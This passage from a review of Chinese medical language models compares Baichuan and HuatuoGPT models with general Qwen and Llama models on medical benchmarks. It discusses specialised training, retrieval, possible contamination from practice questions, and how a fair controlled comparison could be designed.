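Baichuan-M1 did much better than Qwen2.5-14B on the American questions, but both averaged about 82% on the four Chinese tests. Qwen may already have learned most of what these tests cover, perhaps partly from practice questions. The models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the medical text. It suggests that a very large amount of medical text doesn't guarantee a large gain on Chinese examinations.

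In *Baichuan-M2*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the next model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They continued its pre-training on medical text, including recent guidelines, and tuned it on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The first round clearly improved the model's reasoning about diagnosis and treatment, but improved its answers to medical knowledge questions less. They expected this, because they designed that round to improve reasoning.

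*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared Baichuan-M2 with the general model Qwen2.5-32B by win rate, which reflects how often a model outscores the others in the comparison. Baichuan-M2's win rate was 0.552 and Qwen's was 0.500. But Baichuan-M2, unlike this version of Qwen, reasons before it answers, which could explain some of its lead.

Their results for two larger reasoning models allow a closer comparison. On tasks with checkable answers, Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 0.598 and Qwen3-235B, a general model of the same size, had 0.603. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 led by 0.568 to 0.516. Medical training may therefore have improved the model's written answers more than its knowledge. However, the open-ended tasks include HealthBench, which grades answers against lists of criteria, and Baichuan trains its models against similar lists. In addition, most of the tests are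 in English.

The most direct evidence on Chinese practice comes from a comparison of Baichuan-M2 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. Medical experts preferred Baichuan-M2 in 67% of comparisons for communication, 43% for diagnosis and 34% for safety, and it led in every category. Dou and colleagues attribute its lead partly to closer agreement with Chinese guidelines. But the study is small and comes from Baichuan-M2's developer. It also did not test Qwen2.5-32B, the model Baichuan-M2 was built on, so the advantage could come from Qwen's Chinese training rather than Baichuan's medical training.

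HuatuoGPT-o1 shows how much the base model can matter. Its developers tuned both Llama and Qwen models for medical reasoning, and Yang and colleagues tested the two largest versions on fewer than 200 questions. In one run, the Llama version scored 73.3% in English and 61.0% in Chinese, while the Qwen version scored 74.9% and 70.1%. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also found that medical models built on Qwen did better than most on a Chinese test. Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average across all the tests in that comparison.

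### Objections to specialised training and retrieval

**Specialised models can lose general ability.** In early experiments, the developers of Baichuan-M1 found it hard to improve a finished model's medical ability without making it worse at other things, so they trained M1 from scratch. To limit this loss in Baichuan-M2, Baichuan mixed medical, general and mathematical text in the ratio 2:2:1, and penalised the model when its predictions on the general and mathematical text moved away from those of the original model.

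Baichuan-M2 matched or beat Qwen3-32B on seven general tests, which is encouraging. But it was built from a different model, so the comparison can't show whether it lost any general ability in training.

A model that learned an old dose in training may keep giving it after the guideline changes. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which a program splits the model's answers into single claims during training and searches guidelines and other authoritative sources for evidence on each. The program avoids about 85% of the searches by reusing earlier verdicts on similar claims, but this can treat two slightly different doses as the same. The checks stop when training ends, so they can't account for later guideline changes.

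Retrieval is easier to update, but only if someone maintains the collection. If it contains both the old and the new edition of a guideline, a search for matching words may return either. Each passage needs a date and a country, and the hospital has to remove editions that are no longer valid.

**Better scores may come from practice questions.** The result for Llama 3 supports this. Qiu and colleagues tuned both versions on the same questions, so those questions can't explain the gain from the corpus, but the corpus may also contain examination questions. Practice questions can still teach real medical facts. Baichuan-M1's developers had a model turn facts from textbooks and guidelines into new examination questions for training. Testing a model on patients' free-text questions would show whether it can use those facts outside an examination.

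### What would a fair test hold fixed?

Results can depend on how researchers prompt the models and grade their answers. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) chose the best prompt separately for each medical model and its base model, and only two of the seven medical models then did significantly better than their base models. Warner and colleagues found that medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so they wrote a grading program that accepts correct answers in several forms.

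A fair test would start with a single model and compare several versions of it:

| Version | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | The starting point |
| Further pre-training on general Chinese text | The effect of more Chinese |
| Further pre-training on as much Chinese medical text | The effect of the medical content |
| Further pre-training on as much English medical text | The effect of the text's language |
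| Unchanged model with retrieval from the same Chinese medical text | Retrieval compared with training |
| Unchanged model with the right passage supplied by hand | How many errors come from the search |

Every version of the model would get the same tuning, equally careful prompts and the same amount of reasoning. The questions would have to be newer than all the training text, and each would exist in Chinese and English. Some would have the same answer everywhere, while the answers to others would depend on Chinese guidelines. A general test before and after training would show any loss of other abilities.

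If general Chinese text helped as much as Chinese medical text, and mainly on questions asked in Chinese, the model's main problem was probably the language. If only the medical text helped, and mainly on the guideline questions in both languages, the model probably lacked local knowledge.
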